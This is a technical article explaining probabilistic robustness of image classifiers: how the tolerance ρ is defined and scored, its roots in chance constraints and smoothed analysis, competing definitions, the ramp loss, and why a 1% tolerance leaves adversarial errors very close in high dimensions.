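# Probabilistic robustness of classifiers: tolerating errors on a small fraction ρ of perturbations

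## What it means to be robust to most perturbations

Probabilistic robustness is a standard for judging classifiers, programs that sort inputs such as images into a fixed list of classes. A classifier meets the standard at a given input if the probability that a small random change to that input causes an error is at most a chosen tolerance, ρ. The standard falls between two older ones. One measures average accuracy under random noise, and the other, adversarial robustness, requires that no small change cause an error. Researchers began proposing probabilistic robustness for neural networks in 2018, mainly for settings where disturbances come from the environment rather than from someone trying to deceive the classifier.

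### Inputs, perturbations and the ε-ball

An input x has a correct label y. If x is a digital image, it is a list of d numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, and so a point in d-dimensional space. The classifier h assigns one of K classes to every point in that space. A neural network usually does this by computing a score for each class and picking the highest. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce a loss, which measures how wrong an output is. The simplest is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Its slope is zero except where it jumps between these values, so training can't use the slope to adjust the parameters. In practice, training uses a smoother loss such as the cross-entropy, which rises as the network assigns less probability to the correct class.

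A perturbation δ is a change added to the input x, so that the classifier receives x + δ. A norm measures the size of the perturbation. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the numbers in the input, and the maximum norm is the largest absolute change to any one of them. The ε-ball is the set of all perturbations of size at most ε, the perturbation radius. It is a round ball in the Euclidean norm and a cube with sides of length 2ε in the maximum norm.

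The choice of norm affects how large a perturbation can be. For small colour images with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, a common radius is 8/255 in the maximum norm, so every channel of every pixel can change by up to eight brightness steps at once. A 32 by 32 image has 3,072 channel values, and a perturbation that changes each by the full 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.74 (own calculation), roughly 55 times the nominal radius.

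If the classifier labels x correctly but mislabels some x + δ in the ball, that x + δ is an adversarial example. People often cannot see the difference between the two images. An attack is a procedure for finding adversarial examples. A standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves the input a short distance in the direction that raises the loss and projects it back onto the ball whenever it lands outside.

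### The two older yardsticks

To measure accuracy under noise, an evaluator chooses a perturbation distribution r over the ball, often the uniform one, and draws perturbations from r for each test input. The average noise accuracy is the fraction of perturbed inputs, across all test inputs and draws, that the classifier labels correctly. Training on noisy copies of the data aims to raise this accuracy. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) trace the practice to 1992 in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*.

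The definition of adversarial robustness doesn't use a probability distribution over perturbations. *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* (2026) defines a network as robust at x if h(x′) = y for every x′ within distance ε of x, so a single misclassified point in that ball is enough for failure. Checking every point is rarely feasible for a large network, so evaluators usually report adversarial accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier still labels correctly after a particular attack has altered them. This figure can overestimate robustness but not underestimate it, because the attack may miss an adversarial example.

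The two measures can lead to nearly opposite conclusions about how robust a network is. Robey and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, and tested it on perturbations of size up to ε = 8/255 in the maximum norm. It labelled 94.38% of the unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy was 91.31% under uniform random noise but only 1.25% under a PGD attack.

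### The definition, with four inputs

The intermediate standard keeps the distribution r and applies it to one input at a time. The local failure probability at x is the probability that a perturbation drawn from r makes the classifier wrong there:

p(x) = Pr over δ ~ r of the event h(x + δ) ≠ y.

For a tolerance ρ between 0 and 1, the classifier is (ε, ρ)-probabilistically robust at x if p(x) ≤ ρ. At ρ = 0.01, an input passes if the classifier labels it correctly under at least 99% of the perturbations, weighted by r. The classifier's score on a test set, which Robey and colleagues call ProbAcc(ρ), is the share of inputs that pass.

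Probabilistic robustness involves two probabilities that are easy to confuse. The inner one is over random perturbations of a single fixed input. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* (2026) interprets it as a long-run frequency, the fraction of successes in an endless series of independent random perturbations. The outer one is over the choice of input. A ProbAcc(0.01) of 90% therefore means that 90% of inputs have a failure probability of at most 1%. It does not mean that the classifier is right 90% or 99% of the time under noise.

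Suppose a test set has four inputs, A to D, with local failure probabilities of 0, 0.004, 0.03 and 0.6. Suppose also that no perturbation in the ball causes an error on A. The scores in the last row were calculated for this report.

| Input | Local failure probability | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.01 | Every perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | passes | passes | passes |
| B | 0.004 | passes | passes | fails |
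| C | 0.03 | passes | fails | fails |
| D | 0.6 | fails | fails | fails |
| Score | average noise accuracy 84.15% | 75% | 50% | 25% |

The average noise accuracy is 1 minus the mean of the four failure probabilities, so reliable inputs can make up for an unreliable one. With ProbAcc they can't, because each input is compared with the tolerance separately. The four probabilities sum to 0.634, and input D accounts for 0.6 of that. If retraining cut D's failure probability from 0.6 to 0.2, the average would rise to 94.15%, but neither ProbAcc score would change, because D would still fail at both tolerances. If the original total of 0.634 were instead spread evenly, so that each input failed with probability 0.1585, the average would stay at 84.15% but ProbAcc(0.1) would drop from 75% to zero.

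The threshold also hides some differences in error rate. At ρ = 0.01, C and D both count as non-robust, although C fails on 3% of perturbations and D fails on more than half. A and B both count as robust, although only A has no errors.

### Where the idea came from

Requirements that may fail with a small stated probability are much older than neural networks. *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs* (Nemirovski and Shapiro, 2006) credits several founders, the earliest being Charnes, Cooper and Symonds. Their *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (1958) schedules the production of heating oil when weather and demand are uncertain. A plan that met demand in every conceivable winter would require storing a great deal of oil. A chance constraint instead "permits constraint violations up to specified probability limits", as *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing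 under Chance Constraints* (Charnes and Cooper, 1963) puts it.

In Nemirovski and Shapiro's notation, the planner minimises a cost over decisions x subject to Prob{F(x, ξ) ≤ 0} ≥ 1 − α, where ξ is the uncertain data and F(x, ξ) ≤ 0 is the requirement. This constraint becomes the pass condition at one input when the classifier replaces the decision, the perturbation replaces ξ, a correct label replaces the requirement and ρ replaces α. Nemirovski and Shapiro describe the chance constraint as a compromise, since enforcing the requirement for all values of ξ may be too costly or impossible. They also name two drawbacks that apply to classifiers too: the planner has to know the distribution of ξ, and where simulation is the only way to check the constraint, the check requires too much computation as α gets small.

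The second ancestor is smoothed analysis, which Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng introduced in 2001 to explain the speed of the simplex method, a 1947 procedure for finding the best solution to a system of linear constraints. The method is fast in practice, yet mathematicians had constructed inputs on which it takes exponentially long. Worst-case analysis judges an algorithm "under the most contrived circumstances", as Spielman and Teng (2008) put it in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, while average-case analysis uses random inputs that may look nothing like real ones. Smoothed analysis adds a little Gaussian noise to an input, computes the expected running time, and takes the maximum of that expectation over all inputs. Spielman and Teng proved that, by this measure, a version of the simplex method runs in time polynomial in the size of the problem and in 1/σ, where σ sets the size of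 the noise. The slow inputs still exist, but a little random noise almost always moves a problem away from them. Spielman and Teng's short survey of the same name says that an algorithm with a good smoothed analysis does well on almost all inputs in every small neighbourhood, which is close to what probabilistic robustness asks of a classifier. However, smoothed analysis takes the worst neighbourhood, whereas ProbAcc counts the acceptable ones.

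Three groups brought the idea to neural networks within a few months of each other. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, started from formal verification, which tries to prove that no input in a given region violates some property. They objected that a yes-or-no answer doesn't measure how robust a network is once a counterexample has been found, and that proofs are infeasible for large networks. Their example was a network that identifies objects in the path of an autonomous vehicle. It will almost certainly make some errors, but the manufacturer still has to decide whether the vehicle is safe to deploy. The paper proposed estimating the probability of a violation under a chosen distribution of inputs. It argued that most applications have some acceptable level of risk, so it is enough to show that the probability is below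 that level.

Weng, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *PROVEN*, also began with verification, but wanted a guaranteed bound on the probability in place of an estimate. The disturbances they had in mind were mundane, among them the rounding of data to coarser values, the preprocessing of inputs and background noise. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a property under the name "probabilistic robustness" and confined it expressly to non-adversarial settings. Requiring correct behaviour at every nearby point is too strong there, they argued, because nearby points are not equally likely and a failure at a very unlikely one may be acceptable in practice. (Their version concerns random pairs of nearby inputs, and so differs from the definition above.)

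All three works assessed networks that were already trained. Robey and colleagues made the standard a training goal by seeking, among the available classifiers, the one that minimises the probability, over inputs, that the local failure probability exceeds ρ. They wanted a criterion between the average and the worst case, controlled by a single interpretable number, which earlier intermediate criteria lacked. One of these replaced the maximum loss over the ball with a power mean of the losses, but it was hard to tell what a given exponent meant for robustness. ρ is easier to interpret, since setting it to 0.01 means tolerating errors on at most 1% of perturbations. Zhao (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Deep Learning*, tabulates fifteen studies on measuring such quantities, most of them on image classification.

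### The motive and the objection

Robey and colleagues start from a premise shared by chance constraints and smoothed analysis, that a few rare events account for a disproportionate share of the performance lost by worst-case solutions. Adversarial training, which trains on the perturbations that an attack finds most damaging, gives those perturbations full weight however improbable they are. In Robey and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results, a network trained against PGD scored 84.38% on unaltered images, ten points below the ordinary network. If the perturbations responsible for that loss fill only a tiny fraction of the ball, a tolerance of 1% might recover most of the accuracy and still cover nearly everything that random noise will produce. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir, 2026) similarly gives extreme perturbations less weight in training so that the classifier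 does not over-adapt to them.

The same experiment directly supports half of this premise. The ordinary network had a ProbAcc(0.01) of 79.17% and an adversarial accuracy of 1.25%. So for at least 77.92% of the test images (own calculation), PGD found an error within the radius, while at most about one random perturbation in a hundred caused an error. Errors near most images are therefore rare under uniform noise. These percentages cannot establish whether those rare errors also make worst-case robustness hard to achieve.

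Even if errors are rare, an attacker can look for them. An attack searches for perturbations that increase the loss, regardless of how probable they are under r. The network that Robey and colleagues trained for probabilistic robustness passed on 88.55% of test images at ρ = 0.01, but its accuracy under the PGD attack was 0.71%, lower than the ordinary network's. Random sampling can also find errors. Input B in the table passes at both tolerances with a failure probability of 0.004, but a person who could submit unlimited noisy copies of it would hit an error after 250 attempts on average (own calculation). Weng and colleagues cite earlier work in which random Gaussian noise fooled Google's commercial image-recognition service.

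Most authors apply the worst-case and probabilistic views to different settings. Zhao assigns the worst-case view to security and malicious settings, and the probabilistic view to reliability and safety, where it is enough to keep the risk below an acceptable level. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2024) reports that the German specification DIN SPEC 92001-2 similarly separates robustness to deliberate attacks from robustness to data corruption. The survey gives blur, rain, snow and changes of brightness as typical corruptions. Uniform noise in a small cube resembles none of these, so a tolerance defined over such noise may have little relevance even in benign settings.

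The division applies to what an evaluator should measure and need not determine how to train a classifier. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 229 trained models and found that adversarial training usually raised probabilistic robustness too, in most cases by more than the methods designed for that purpose. However, it lowered accuracy on unaltered inputs.

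## Writing the definition down, and the choices that change the score

The condition p(x) ≤ ρ leaves several details open, and researchers have made different choices about them. Two evaluators can test the same classifier with the same noise and report scores fifteen points apart without either making a mistake.

### The true label or the classifier's own prediction

The local failure probability p(x) counts a perturbation δ as a failure when h(x + δ) differs from the correct label y. Zhao instead counts a failure when h(x + δ) differs from h(x), the classifier's answer on the unperturbed input. This version needs no labels, so an operator can apply it to inputs that arrive after deployment, before anyone knows their correct labels.

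The two versions agree when the classifier labels x correctly, because then h(x) = y. When it mislabels x, they can disagree completely. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a cat "dog", and labels 99.5% of the perturbed copies "dog" and the rest "cat". The failure probability is 0.005 measured against the classifier's own prediction and 0.995 measured against the true label, so at ρ = 0.01 the photograph passes the first version and fails the second. If 99.5% of the copies are instead labeled "cat", the results swap. A classifier that labels every image "dog" would score 100% on the own-prediction version at every tolerance, even though its accuracy on ten equally common classes would be 10%. The own-prediction score therefore measures stability, and it means little without the accuracy on unperturbed inputs (the clean accuracy).

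Some papers mix the two. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* uses the true label in its formula, but its text describes the probability that the prediction "remains unchanged". PRBench has the same mismatch. *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (2025) calls a perturbed input adversarial if its predicted label differs from that of x, but defines robustness for an input-label pair. The discrepancy makes no difference for inputs the classifier gets right, which may be why it has persisted.

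### Whether the unperturbed input must be correct

When p(x) is defined with the true label and a uniform distribution on the ball, it doesn't depend on h(x), because any single point, including the unperturbed input, has probability zero. An input that the classifier gets wrong therefore still passes if the classifier gets at least a fraction 1 − ρ of its neighbours right.

*It Begins with a Boundary* (Bungert, García Trillos and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the consequence with two data points in a plane, one blue and one red. A sensible classifier would divide the plane between them. A pathological classifier adds a thin red spike that reaches the blue point and mislabels it. The spike takes up so little of the ball around the blue point that the failure probability there stays below ρ. Both classifiers therefore have zero loss by the criterion of Robey and colleagues, although the one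 with the spike is wrong on half the data. In another of the paper's examples, the misclassified region is only the data point itself, which has probability zero, so the classifier passes at any tolerance.

Adversarial robustness doesn't have this problem. The ball contains x, so a misclassified input always counts as a failure. Bungert and colleagues build their repair on that observation. They split the adversarial error rate into the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong and the share that it gets right but that have an error within ε. They keep the first part and soften the second, which now includes a correctly classified input only if p(x) > ρ. The sum is the average over inputs of

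max{ 1[h(x) ≠ y], 1[p(x) > ρ] },

where 1[·] is 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The loss at each input is thus the larger of the clean loss and the probabilistic loss. The spiky classifier now has an average loss of 1/2, and the sensible one still has zero.

Such points also occur in trained networks. Bungert and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 using Robey and colleagues' method with ρ = 0.01, then drew 100 perturbations of every training and test image that it misclassified. For the vast majority of these images, the network also misclassified all 100 perturbed copies. For others, it classified most of the copies correctly, in some cases nearly all. Training with the repaired loss did not eliminate these pathological points, and the paper reports no strong evidence that it reduced their number, at this tolerance or at three larger ones.

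Bungert and colleagues blame the training procedure, which has to estimate the probabilistic loss from a small random sample. That may be part of the reason, but their theorem was also unlikely to help. It covers only the limit as ρ goes to zero, and it guarantees only that a misclassified input has misclassified neighbours with some positive probability. A misclassified image could still have 99 correctly classified copies out of 100. Nearly every network already meets the theorem's condition, because if a wrong class has strictly the highest score at x and the scores vary continuously, that class also has the highest score throughout some small ball around x.

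One result in Robey and colleagues' tables suggests that the effect can be large. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, they trained a network against a fast one-step attack. It correctly labelled 80.69% of the clean images but 85.55% of the noisy copies. The images it got right when clean can account for at most 80.69 points of the second figure, so it must also have correctly labelled, on average, at least a quarter of the noisy copies of the images it got wrong when clean (own calculation).

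### A threshold or an average

Many authors skip the threshold and average the local failure probability over inputs. Zhao lists such an average as "total statistical robustness", and Zhang and colleagues score their classifiers this way in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*.

Average accuracy under noise and ProbAcc constrain each other only loosely. Suppose ProbAcc(0.01) is 90%. The inputs that pass are classified correctly on at least 99% of their perturbations, and those that fail on anywhere from none to just under 99%. The average accuracy could then be anywhere between 89.1% and 99.9% (own calculation). Conversely, by Markov's inequality, the share of inputs whose failure probability exceeds ρ is at most the average failure probability divided by ρ, which is a weak limit when ρ is small. In the PRBench results of Zhang and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network trained against PGD had an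 average accuracy of 99.63% under uniform noise of radius 0.03. This average implies only that ProbAcc(0.01) is at least 63% (own calculation), whereas the measured value was 98.01%.

The choice also changes how far apart two classifiers seem. An ordinarily trained network in the same comparison averaged 97.64%, about two points below the PGD-trained one, but its ProbAcc(0.01) was 89.82%, about eight points below.

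### One input or random pairs of inputs

Mangal and colleagues don't fix an input at all. Write f(x) for the network's vector of class probabilities and D for the distribution of real inputs. Their property is

Pr over x, x′ ~ D of [ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖ ≤ k‖x′ − x‖, given that ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε ] ≥ 1 − ρ.

The inequality inside the brackets is a Lipschitz condition, which limits the change in the output to k times the change in the input, so Zhao calls the property probabilistic Lipschitzness.

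This property can disagree with the other versions in both directions, because it depends on how much the output changes and not on which class comes first. Suppose k = 1, two inputs are 0.03 apart, and the change in the output is measured by its largest component, so that no class probability may change by more than 0.03. If the probabilities of two classes go from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, each changes by only 0.02, so the pair satisfies the condition even though the label flips. If they go from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.60 and 0.40, the pair violates the condition even though the label stays the same.

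This definition also uses a single probability, whereas ProbAcc nests one inside another. The tolerance applies to the whole population of close pairs, so a network can pass even if a rare kind of input fails with all its neighbours. Mangal and colleagues wanted a statement about the whole network, because checking chosen inputs one by one gives no guarantee for the rest, and they saw no principled way to choose which inputs to check. They expect most practical networks to violate the stricter condition that every close pair have equal outputs. No classifier with a boundary between two classes can meet that condition, since some close pairs lie on opposite sides of the boundary.

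The drawback is that the definition depends heavily on D. Both x and x′ are drawn from the distribution of real inputs, so x′ is a second natural input, not a noisy copy of x. Two independently drawn photographs are hardly ever within 8/255 of each other in every channel, so for such data the property concerns pairs that almost never occur. Where D is unknown, Mangal and colleagues suggest using a standard distribution instead.

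"Probabilistic" can also describe certified accuracy, which *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) observes is the probability that a randomly drawn input comes with a proof that no perturbation in its ball causes an error. Only the input is random there, and the perturbation is still the worst one. Readers therefore can't tell from the word alone whether it refers to a random input or a random perturbation.

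### From right or wrong to general losses

A network can be barely right or badly wrong, and losses such as the cross-entropy record the difference. To carry the tolerance over to them, Robey and colleagues begin with the worst-case loss at an input. It is the smallest number u that the loss never exceeds anywhere in the ball. They then allow exceptions with total probability up to ρ:

ρ-ess sup ℓ = the smallest u such that Pr over δ ~ r of [ ℓ(h(x + δ), y) > u ] ≤ ρ.

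This is the ρ-essential supremum, long known in finance as value at risk. With ρ = 0 it becomes the ordinary essential supremum, which is the true maximum except that it ignores sets of probability zero. For the 0-1 loss it is 1 if p(x) > ρ and 0 otherwise, so its average over inputs is 1 − ProbAcc(ρ), and the general definition includes the earlier one as a special case.

Suppose the cross-entropy at some input is 0.2 on 97% of perturbations, 1.5 on another 2.5% and 6 on the last 0.5%. The table also gives the CVaR, the mean loss over the worst fraction ρ of perturbations (own calculation). At ρ = 0, the CVaR is its limit as ρ approaches 0.

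| Tolerance ρ | ρ-essential supremum | CVaR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.43 |

At ρ = 0.01 the ρ-essential supremum is 1.5. It would still be 1.5 if the loss on the worst perturbations rose from 6 to 600, but the CVaR would increase. The CVaR is a safe substitute because it is never smaller than the ρ-essential supremum, and it is much easier to minimise.

A ρ-essential supremum of the cross-entropy below ln 2, or about 0.69, also shows that the network misclassifies at most a fraction ρ of the perturbations. The cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class, so below ln 2 that probability is above one half and the label must be right. The input in the table therefore passes at ρ = 0.05. At ρ = 0.01 the value of 1.5 doesn't determine whether the input passes, because with many classes a probability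 of 0.22 can still be the highest.

The papers' formulas contain errors and conflicting notation that can mislead anyone implementing them. Let F(u) be the probability that the loss is at most u. By the definition above, the ρ-essential supremum is the (1−ρ)-quantile, F⁻¹(1−ρ), but Robey and colleagues later write it as F⁻¹(ρ), which contradicts their own definition. At ρ = 0.01 the correct formula gives the 99th percentile of the loss and the misprint gives the 1st, so a program that used the misprint would ignore nearly all the perturbations that matter. Robey and colleagues and Bungert and colleagues also use opposite conventions for the subscript on CVaR. The mean over the worst 5% has subscript 0.95 in the former paper and 0.05 in the latter. Bungert and colleagues also misprint the pass condition for ProbAcc, requiring the probability of a correct label to be greater than ρ, where Robey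 and colleagues require at least 1 − ρ. Under the misprinted condition, an image would pass at ρ = 0.01 with 2% of its copies correct.

### The ramp loss

What does CVaR do to the 0-1 loss? Bungert and colleagues work it out from the formula

CVaR = the minimum over all numbers α of α + E[(ℓ − α)₊]/ρ,

where (z)₊ is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. The 0-1 loss is 1 with probability p = p(x) and 0 with probability 1 − p, so the expression to minimise is

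G(α) = α + p(1 − α)₊/ρ + (1 − p)(−α)₊/ρ.

For α above 1 both later terms vanish and G(α) = α, which is more than G(1) = 1. For α below 0 the slope of G is 1 − 1/ρ. That is negative, so G falls until α reaches 0. Between 0 and 1 the last term vanishes and G is a straight line from p/ρ to 1, which has its minimum at one of its ends. Hence

CVaR of the 0-1 loss = min{ p(x)/ρ, 1 }.

This is the ramp loss, which rises in proportion to the failure probability p(x) and stays at 1 once p(x) reaches ρ. If errors fill less than a fraction ρ of the ball, the worst fraction ρ contains all of them and some correct answers, so its mean loss is p(x)/ρ. If errors fill ρ or more, the worst fraction consists entirely of errors, so its mean loss is 1.

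Robey and colleagues first describe CVaR as the average of all losses at or above the quantile. This is right for continuous distributions, but it can give the wrong value for the 0-1 loss, which isn't continuous. For an input with p(x) = 0.004 and ρ = 0.01, the quantile is 0. Every perturbation has a loss of at least 0, so the average includes all of them and comes to 0.004 instead of the correct 0.4.

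For the four inputs A to D of the earlier table, with failure probabilities 0, 0.004, 0.03 and 0.6, the ramp losses at ρ = 0.01 are 0, 0.4, 1 and 1. Their mean is 0.6, while the hard threshold gives 0.5 (own calculation). Input B is within the tolerance but still has a ramp loss of 0.4, so minimising the ramp loss favours reducing errors even on inputs that already meet the requirement. The ramp loss is never below the threshold loss, so 1 minus the mean ramp loss is a lower bound on ProbAcc, here 40% against a true 50%.

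The ramp also avoids a problem with the hard threshold, for which the usual way of proving that a best classifier exists fails. Bungert and colleagues illustrate this with a red and a blue point whose balls overlap, setting ρ to nine tenths of the overlap's share of a ball. Any classifier that gives each colour between 40% and 60% of the overlap, and gets the rest of both balls right, has zero loss, however it interleaves the colours. Classifiers with ever finer stripes can therefore approach a uniform half-and-half mixture, which is not a classifier. They give no existence proof for the hard threshold, but they prove that a best classifier exists for the ramp, the smallest concave function above the threshold, with or without the repair. The repaired loss at each input is the larger of the clean 0-1 loss and the ramp, so a misclassified input with p(x) = 0.004 has a loss of 1 instead of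 0.4.

### Which inputs to count

Robey and colleagues define ProbAcc(ρ) as a proportion of all test inputs. In PRBench, Zhang and colleagues calculate the proportion only over the inputs that the classifier labels correctly before perturbation. They examined Robey and colleagues' code, call its inclusion of misclassified images a "potential evaluation inconsistency", and say they corrected it. They argue that a classifier that keeps giving the same wrong label under noise is "robustly wrong" and should get no credit.

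The objection is sound against the own-prediction version but has little force against the formula that both papers print, which compares the prediction with the true label. An image that is misclassified both when clean and under noise also fails in Robey and colleagues' count. The only misclassified images that pass there are Bungert and colleagues' pathological points, which are wrong at the centre and right nearly everywhere else. PRBench also supports its objection by quoting an earlier paper's statement that the robustness of a misclassified sample "should be 0", but a robustness of zero would count the sample as a failure rather than remove it from the denominator.

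So there are three ways of counting, and they can rank classifiers differently. The following numbers are invented.

| | Classifier X | Classifier Y |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Correct when clean | 950 | 840 |
| Correct when clean, and p(x) ≤ ρ | 870 | 820 |
| Wrong when clean, but p(x) ≤ ρ | 5 | 2 |
| Score over all images | 87.5% | 82.2% |
| Score over all images, clean errors count as failures | 87.0% | 82.0% |
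| Score over images correct when clean | 91.6% | 97.6% |

X wins on the first two scores and Y on the third. Real classifiers show the same reversal. In PRBench, the PGD-trained network scores 98.01% on ProbAcc(0.01) and the ordinary network 89.82%, but the PGD-trained network has a lower clean accuracy, 83.83% against 94.85%. Multiplying each score by the clean accuracy gives the share of all images that are correct when clean and also pass. The ordinary network then leads by 85.2% to 82.2% (own calculation).

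The third score measures how often a right answer survives noise, which is reasonable to ask, but it is seriously flawed as a target because a classifier can improve it by getting its fragile images wrong. If X mislabeled the 80 images that it now gets right but that exceed the tolerance, its score would rise from 91.6% to 100%. Counting clean errors as failures removes that incentive, gives no credit for the pathological points, and keeps the score at or below the clean accuracy. The score that does this is therefore the safest of the three to use in a requirement.

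The denominator also matters when comparing columns within one table. PRBench calculates adversarial accuracy over all test images, but ProbAcc only over those the network classifies correctly without perturbation. The PGD-trained network's 49.46% under a 20-step PGD attack and its 98.01% ProbAcc under random noise are therefore percentages of different sets of images. Over all test images, the 98.01% becomes the 82.2% calculated above.

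The same caution applies to averages. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (Zhang et al.) reports a score of 95.26% under noise for a network with a clean accuracy of 82.00%. Noise is unlikely to correct that many errors, so the score probably leaves out images that the network gets wrong when clean. *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification* follows the PRBench protocol and reports a score of 40.20% under motion blur and a clean accuracy of 90.68%. If it also uses the protocol's denominator, and so counts only images classified correctly when clean, then on average the network classifies only about 36.5% of all images correctly both when clean and when blurred (own calculation). The drop from clean accuracy would then be larger than the two reported figures suggest.

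### A sentence that fixes the choices

A requirement that settles all these points can still fit into one sentence:

> For at least [q]% of [all inputs in test set T], the classifier outputs [the true label] on the unperturbed input and, with probability at least 1 − [ρ], on the input plus a perturbation drawn from [r] on the [norm] ball of radius [ε].

With the blanks filled in, it might read:

> For at least 80% of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, the classifier outputs the true label on the unperturbed image and, with probability at least 0.99, on the image with random noise added. The noise is drawn uniformly from the maximum-norm ball of radius 8/255. Pixel values are scaled from 0 to 1, and the noisy image is clipped to that range.

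An evaluator who prefers the PRBench count would write "of the images that the classifier labels correctly when unperturbed" and say how many there are. Clipping is part of the description of r because it changes the perturbations. A black pixel can't get darker, so on a black background clipping cancels about half of the changes.

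## What a tolerance says about the nearest error

The network that Robey and colleagues trained for probabilistic robustness met a tolerance of 1% on most CIFAR-10 images, yet a PGD attack fooled it on almost all of them. Geometry explains how both can be true. If an input's local failure probability is exactly ρ and the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, the distance to the nearest error depends only on ρ, the shape of the ball and the direction of the boundary. For images, this distance is usually a small fraction of ε. If the boundary can curve freely, ρ barely constrains the distance.

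### A flat boundary in a round ball

Let the perturbation distribution be uniform on the Euclidean ball of radius ε around x. Suppose the classifier is correct on x's side of a plane at distance t from x and wrong everywhere beyond it. The plane cuts a cap off the ball, and the local failure probability is the cap's share of the ball's volume. Let v_ρ be the distance at which that share is exactly ρ.

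Only one component of the perturbation matters, namely its component s along the line from x straight to the plane. The perturbation causes an error when s > t. The slice of the ball at height s is itself a ball, of dimension d − 1 and radius √(ε² − s²), so the density of s is proportional to

(1 − s²/ε²)^((d−1)/2).

When d is large and s is small compared with ε, this is close to exp(−ds²/2ε²), a normal curve with standard deviation ε/√d. The failure probability is then about 1 − Φ(t√d/ε), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Setting this equal to ρ gives

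v_ρ ≈ ε·z/√d, with z = Φ⁻¹(1 − ρ).

Robey and colleagues derive the same formula. A random perturbation in 3,072 dimensions nearly always has a length close to ε, but its component in any one direction is typically about ε/55 because the length is spread over all the dimensions. An attacker can put the whole length into the direction of the nearest error.

The values in the table were calculated for this report from the exact density. The dimensions listed are those of ordinary space, a 28 by 28 grey image, a CIFAR-10 image and a 224 by 224 colour image.

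| Dimension d | Nearest error at ρ = 0.01 | Nearest error at ρ = 10⁻⁹ | ρ at which the nearest error is ε/2 away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.88ε | 1.00ε | 0.16 |
| 784 | 0.083ε | 0.21ε | 3 × 10⁻⁵¹ |
| 3,072 | 0.042ε | 0.11ε | about 10⁻¹⁹⁴ |
| 150,528 | 0.0060ε | 0.015ε | about 10⁻⁹⁴⁰⁶ |

In three dimensions, a 1% tolerance is nearly equivalent to adversarial robustness. For a CIFAR-10 image, the same tolerance allows an error at about a twenty-fourth of the radius ε, and a tolerance ten million times stricter still allows one at about a ninth. An error at ε/2 corresponds to a failure probability of 10⁻¹⁹⁴, which no feasible amount of sampling could confirm. The normal approximation is useless at that distance because it gives about 10⁻¹⁶⁹, which is too large by a factor of 10²⁵.

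Adding more flat boundaries moves the nearest error only slightly farther away. If 1,000 planes, one for each rival class, all lie at the same distance from a 3,072-dimensional input and their caps barely overlap, each cap can hold only a thousandth of the tolerance. At ρ = 0.01, the planes are then 0.077ε away, compared with 0.042ε for a single plane. For every error to be at least ε/2 away while 1% of perturbations still fail, about 10¹⁹² planes would have to surround the input (own calculation).

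Structural engineers have long used the same approximation in the other direction. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) describes the first-order reliability method, in which the analyst finds the failure point closest to the origin, replaces the failure surface with a plane there, and uses the plane's distance from the origin to estimate the failure probability.

### The same calculation in the maximum norm

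Most image experiments draw perturbations from a cube, changing each channel value independently and uniformly between −ε and ε. Let the classifier's decision depend on a linear score with weights w₁, …, w_d, so that a perturbation δ changes the score by the sum of the products w_iδ_i. Each δ_i has variance ε²/3. The random change in the score therefore has standard deviation ε‖w‖₂/√3, where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean norm of the weights. An attacker moves every channel by the full ε in the harmful direction and changes the score by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The ratio of the worst change to the standard deviation is

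√3·‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂.

With equal weights, the worst perturbation in the cube has an effect of √(3d) standard deviations, which is exactly 96 for d = 3,072. An input with a failure probability of 0.01 is only 2.33 standard deviations from the boundary, so its nearest error in the maximum norm is at 2.33/96, or 0.024, of the radius.

At ε = 8/255 that distance is 0.19 of a brightness step in every channel. Stored images have only whole steps, but an attacker could get the same effect by changing about 600 of the 3,072 values by one step each. At ρ = 10⁻⁹ the distance is still half a step per channel. The failure probability would have to fall to about 10⁻⁵⁴⁷ for the nearest error to be half the radius away (own calculation). This model would explain how a network can pass the 1% test on most images and fail a PGD attack on nearly all of them.

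For cube noise, unlike noise in a round ball, the result depends on how the classifier spreads its weights. If the score uses a single channel, the problem is one-dimensional and the failure probability is (ε − t)/2ε. At ρ = 0.01 the nearest error is then at 0.98ε, so the gap between random and worst-case noise nearly disappears. Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, point out this case and prove the general relation. They fix the tolerance and find the noise radius at which the failure probability reaches it. For cube noise, that radius is the distance to the nearest error times ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, up to constants that depend on the tolerance. This factor ranges from 1 for a single weight to √d for equal weights. For weights in a random direction it is about 0.80√d, which reduces the 96 standard deviations to 77 (own calculation).

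They prove a similar relation for Gaussian noise with any pattern of correlations. This relation depends on how much of the noise falls along the direction in which the score changes fastest. For white noise in high dimensions, that amount is very small. It can be much larger for noise that lines up with that direction, as a systematic change of lighting might, and the nearest error is then further away for the same ρ.

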